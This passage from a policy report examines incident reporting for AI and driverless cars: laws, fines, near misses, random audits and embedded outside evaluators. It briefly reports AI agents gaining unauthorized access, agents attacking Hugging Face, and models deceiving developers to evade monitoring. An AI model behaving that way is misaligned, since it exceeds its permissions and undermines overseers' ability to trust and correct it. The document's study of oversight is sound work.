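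Openness can bring bad headlines. When Tesla restored its 17 accounts, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* led with the two crashes involving remote operators and didn't mention that other road users had caused about half of the total. An executive who had argued for keeping the accounts secret could have cited that article. Similarly, journalists can count OpenAI's published cases of misconduct, but they have nothing to count for a developer that publishes none.

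That isn't enough to conclude that candid laboratories get worse press overall. Nobody seems to have compared similar failures, some announced by the developer and others exposed by someone else, which would be needed to tell. The few cases here are mixed. Cruise misled people in October 2023, which spared it one more day of bad coverage but then brought months of it. Australia's prime minister criticized OpenAI's response to the Medicare breach, which the company had taken weeks to report.

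### Did scrutiny cause the secrecy?

The evidence is strongest for Cruise's dealings with the press, because its executives wrote down what they were thinking. They complained about the headlines, chose to respond with a video, and then decided against a correction that would have produced more headlines. They would have had much less reason to do any of this without the harsh and partly mistaken coverage. This supports the worry that judging machines too strictly makes their owners defensive.

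The link to the missing paragraph in the federal report is weaker. The same preoccupation probably distracted the lawyers, but Cruise had also given a paralegal most of the responsibility for these reports, and some of its staff believed that NHTSA wanted only a description of the collision itself. Those weaknesses existed before the crash and might have led to an incomplete report even about an incident that no journalist had noticed.

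Tesla has blacked out its accounts of driver-assistance crashes from every year since 2019, long before it had a robotaxi service, so it seems to have extended an old practice to a new product. It later stopped doing this for robotaxis but not for driver assistance, and its reason isn't clear. Without knowing the reason, you can't say whether public pressure made Tesla more secretive or, eventually, less.

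The known cases also overrepresent clumsy concealment. Cruise is famous because its omission was exposed within two weeks. A company that left out something equally serious, with fewer witnesses and no video, wouldn't be known to us, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often concealment succeeds.

The mine safety study could get closer to establishing a cause because it compared affected mines with unaffected ones. Driverless-car companies all came under the federal order at once, so there is no similar group to compare them with. But two cases show how outsiders can uncover what a company withheld without the company becoming more honest. NHTSA caught Cruise's omission by requesting the raw video instead of relying on the written account. Electrek's reporters identified Tesla's fatal crashes from the times and places that remained visible in the public file.

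## Which reporting rules would bring more failures to light?

Mandatory reporting can reveal serious failures that a company already knows about, but not the ones nobody has noticed. Someone has to look for those, for example by checking random samples of an AI system's ordinary work. The main AI reporting laws in the EU, California and New York mostly depend on a developer noticing a serious harm and telling an official, who doesn't have to tell the public.

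### What the laws cover

The EU's AI Act has two reporting rules for providers, the companies that develop a model or system and put it on the market. Article 55 covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the law describes as posing "systemic risk." Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to a few leading developers.

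| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | August 2, 2025 |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive cases | National authorities or the AI Office | August 2, 2026, but with little effect before December 2027 |
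| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harms, injuries from security breaches or loss of control, some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic harms, security breaches, loss of control | 72 hours | A state office | January 1, 2027 |

In July 2026, the EU postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change Article 73's start date, according to the amendment reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules that define a high-risk system now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Until those rules apply, Article 73 probably covers almost nothing. Under the amendment, some reports also go to the AI Office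 instead of national authorities, mainly when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model.

Article 55 already applies, although the European Commission could enforce it only from August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code is an optional way for developers to comply, and it replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. Companies that sign it must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also watch news reports and incident databases for failures, and give users and outsiders a way to report them.

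### What the laws leave out

The AI Act counts an incident as serious only if it causes harm, which leaves out near misses. The definition in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 55 may also miss failures before release, because the definition of a general-purpose model in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* excludes models that a company is still using for research or prototyping.

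These rules are poorly suited to harms that develop slowly, even serious ones. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when officials began using the algorithm or when the harm to the families ended, so a 15-day deadline has no obvious starting point.

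The American laws are narrower. California counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. That can count before anyone gets hurt, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice probably falls outside both laws.

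OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably wouldn't have met any of the four definitions, since it caused no injury or known damage. Even with a 15-day deadline, the Australian agency would have learned of the breach only two weeks sooner. The deadline wouldn't have shortened the up to 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because these deadlines start only once the company knows. The aviation system's phrase "should have known" would be a useful addition.

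### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim break a reporting system into seven dimensions. The table shows their options and how Article 73 handles each one.

| Dimension | Options | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | Both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outside groups, governments | Companies report to authorities |
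| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety and rights together |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | Harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | The authority knows the company |
| What happens next | Sharing information, publishing it, audits, regulatory action | The company investigates and the authority acts within seven days |

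A hazard is a flaw in the system, and a situation arises when that flaw comes into contact with the outside world. If a dosing program mishandles children's weights, the flaw is a hazard. Using the program on a children's ward creates a situation. A wrong dose is a near miss if a nurse catches it and a harm if it makes a child ill.

The purpose of a reporting system constrains its other design choices. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 aims at both early warning and accountability, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Few systems in other industries achieve both, so Wei and Heim suggest running a separate system for each.

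Who reports also matters. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81 percent of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, a rejected job applicant will complain to the employer, and the software's developer may never hear about it.

### Mandatory or voluntary

Voluntary reporting has a mixed record. The US railroad industry copied aviation's system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it didn't work. AI developers might behave more like railroads than airlines because they compete fiercely and have almost no unions of the kind that helped the Federal Aviation Administration run some of its other voluntary programs.

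Mandatory reporting works better for serious harms. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that compulsory reports from manufacturers make up 90 percent of the entries in the main US database of problems with drugs and medical devices. They also cite a 2023 study by Kesari that found complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches were 13 percent lower in states that closed this loophole.

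A mandate mainly adds a penalty for concealment, so its strength depends on the fine. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the hide-or-report model, if reporting a failure costs $10 million, a $1 million fine makes reporting cheaper than hiding only when the chance of discovery is above 91 percent. The EU can fine a general-purpose model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, and at that level reporting is cheaper once the chance of discovery passes about 3 percent.

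These are maximum fines, and if a company expects a smaller fine, the chance of discovery must be higher to make it report. The main objection to mandatory reporting is the cost of handling trivial reports, which is why legislators limit the mandate to severe harms. A reasonable compromise is to require reports of those harms and accept voluntary reports of everything else.

### Public or confidential

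A company doesn't lose customers over a confidential report, but the public can't tell whether the authority acted on it, and other developers can't learn from the failure. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish the reports filed under the EU's two articles, and that the American laws don't require public disclosure of incidents either. California will publish only an annual summary without company names, starting in 2027.

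The mine-safety results favor publicity, but immediate publication could discourage a company from reporting failures that only it has a record of. One option is to give the authority the full report at once and publish a shorter version later, describing the type of failure, the harm and the fix. A delay would also give developers time to fix security flaws before attackers could read about them and exploit them.

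In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recommends that governments start with security incidents, because governments have decades of practice sharing such data and companies resist sharing it less. He sees H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, as a path from there to broader federal reporting. This is a politically sensible first step, but if governments stop there, they will receive reports of stolen models but not of a credit program that turns away reliable borrowers.

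### Protecting the people who report

McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks fear of lawsuits is the main reason companies don't share incidents. A victim's lawyer would ask a court to make the company hand over any candid account of what went wrong. He recommends that a company's lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing its liability. That might get more faults fixed, but it could also leave victims with less evidence.

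Legal protection directly reduces the risk people take when they report failures. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, but the jump in air traffic controllers' reports under a non-punitive program supports the same conclusion.

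The law can reduce the risk that protection rewards carelessness by protecting a company's report of a failure but not the conduct that caused it. A victim could still sue and obtain the system's logs, but couldn't use the report as evidence. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that reporting an incident doesn't admit wrongdoing. This protection is weaker, because a lawyer could still use the facts in the report.

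This only works if the logs are kept. Wei and Heim warn that companies worried about lawsuits may keep fewer records. The European Commission's *Article 73* partly addresses this by requiring a provider to tell the authorities before it alters a system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A rule on how long developers must keep agents' activity logs would cover the period before anyone suspects a problem.

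### Near misses

Most failures hurt nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

If AI failures follow a similar pattern, near misses could reveal a change in risk much sooner. Suppose a system causes one serious harm and 300 near misses a year. If the risk doubles, a rise to 600 near misses would be much harder to put down to bad luck than a rise to two harms, which could easily happen by chance. The count works as a warning only if people report a similar share of near misses each year, because a campaign to encourage reporting could also double it.

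Reporting a near miss carries little legal risk because there is no victim to sue, and Wei and Heim find general agreement that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. The usual objection is that there would be too many reports. Important reports will get lost in a system that accepts every odd chatbot reply, so the system needs to give examples of what counts, such as an agent that gets access it shouldn't have but does no damage.

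### Looking for what nobody reports

A random audit can find failures that no one has noticed. In the earlier invented example, driverless cars passed cyclists too closely 10,000 times in 10 million miles, and the record contained one of those passes. If an auditor watched recordings of 100,000 of those miles, picked at random, they should find about 100 close passes and could estimate the total to within roughly 20 percent. If close passes rose tenfold, the sample would contain about 1,000. At an average of 25 miles per hour, watching the recordings would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of work for one person.

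The method fails for rare events. A fault that occurs once in 10 million miles has only a 1 percent chance of appearing in that sample. Random audits are best at finding common failures that nobody complains about, such as biased rankings or mediocre advice.

Random checks can reveal errors that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a lender's mistaken refusals. Suppose a lender's software refuses 20,000 people a year, and the lender lends to 200 of them anyway, chosen at random. If 150 repay, then about 15,000 of the 20,000 would probably have repaid if given loans. The lender would lose money on the other 50 loans, so it has little reason to run this test unless a regulator requires it or the lender hopes to find good customers.

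Audits make failures more likely to be discovered, which also gives companies more reason to report the ones they already know about. Most of the evidence for audits comes from other fields. In the hospital study, for example, investigators who checked charts found errors that nobody had reported voluntarily. Besides cost, the main objection is privacy, because checking a chatbot's ordinary output would mean reading other people's conversations.

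Published exposure figures let outsiders interpret the failures already on record, though they don't themselves uncover any. Mengesha and colleagues call a harm "escalating" if it happens more often per use while use holds steady or grows, and "mitigating" if use grows while harm per use holds steady or falls. The two call for different responses, but incident counts can rise in both. Exposure figures could also make reporting less damaging for a large developer, whose list of failures looks worse than a small rival's until readers know how much more people use its product. Companies object that usage figures are trade secrets, though Waymo publishes its mileage.

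Using the same outcome measure for people and machines would help with misplaced blame. A hospital could count wrong doses per thousand prescriptions, with and without the software, regardless of whom investigators held responsible. Blaming nurses then wouldn't hide a higher error rate on wards that use the software. Counts of crashes in which an airbag opens already work this way, because they include such crashes whether a person or a machine was driving. But people and machines often get different work. If a hospital uses the software mainly for its sickest patients, the software will look worse than it is unless the count is adjusted for how sick they are, and the bypass surgeons showed how people react when they don't trust that adjustment.

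### Outsiders with inside access

The chance of discovering a failure inside an AI company depends on who can see the records. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

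OpenAI's version involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

With four groups, a problem is less likely to go unreported because one friendly assessor missed or excused it. But an agreed scope can exclude the part that matters, as when the Hugging Face investigation left out the incidents during training. Anthropic's arrangement seems to provide better access but relies heavily on one organization.

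There is already some evidence that outside scrutiny uncovers failures. Anthropic's staff found the fourth case of unauthorized access by Claude while gathering material for METR, and the outside investigators at OpenAI corrected the public account of why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If assessors raised the chance of discovery from 1 percent to 50 percent, they would do more to encourage reporting than any plausible increase in fines. In the hide-or-report model, the extra penalty needed to make a company report a $10 million failure would fall from $990 million to $10 million.

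The comparison with bank examiners overstates these assessors' authority. Bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while these assessors are there because the companies agreed. Redactions are another weakness, because a reader can't tell whether a blacked-out passage protects a trade secret or hides a failure. If a regulator received the full version, someone without a commercial interest could check.

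### Repairing the crash file

The crash reports in the federal file still take a lot of work to analyze after companies submit them. Teoh and colleagues read every written account and call that method unsustainable, since another analysis that covered just six more months contained nearly 50 percent more incidents. They propose the fixes below, and the last column adapts each one to other AI systems.

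| Problem in the crash file | Proposed repair | Equivalent for other AI |
|---|---|---|
| Several reports of one crash | One record per crash, or a label on the most complete report | One shared record for a failure that several companies report |
| Companies black out whole accounts | Clearer limits, and no complete redactions | A minimum public description of every incident |
| Vague phrases such as "minor damage" | Standard codes, such as "scratched bumper" or "broken glass" | Standard codes for the harm and its severity |
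| Injury categories that don't match police records | The scale that police databases already use | The same outcome measure for people and machines |
| Unclear who was driving at impact | Record whether it was the software, a person in the car or a remote operator | Record whether the AI acted alone or a person approved the action |
| No mileage | Compulsory mileage by month, place and type of operation | Compulsory usage figures by product and type of use |

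They also want the file to distinguish an employee who steers the car remotely from one who only responds to its requests for help. That would have identified the remote operators who drove Teslas into a fence and a barricade, and shown that the Waymo worker who misjudged a school bus made a different kind of mistake.

These changes make outsiders more likely to find patterns in the crashes already on file, and to find them in days instead of months, but they don't make companies more likely to notice a crash. National databases of human drivers' crashes already work this way, which is evidence that this is feasible. Companies may object that publishing monthly mileage by city would reveal their plans to competitors. That is a fair concern for a small operator entering a new market, but a short delay in publication could deal with most of it.

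Standard codes can also omit important details if they replace the written account. Cruise could have chosen the correct codes for a pedestrian crash with a serious injury and still left out the dragging, because a form has boxes only for events that its designers expected. Even under better rules, regulators would need the power to ask for the original recording, as NHTSA did.
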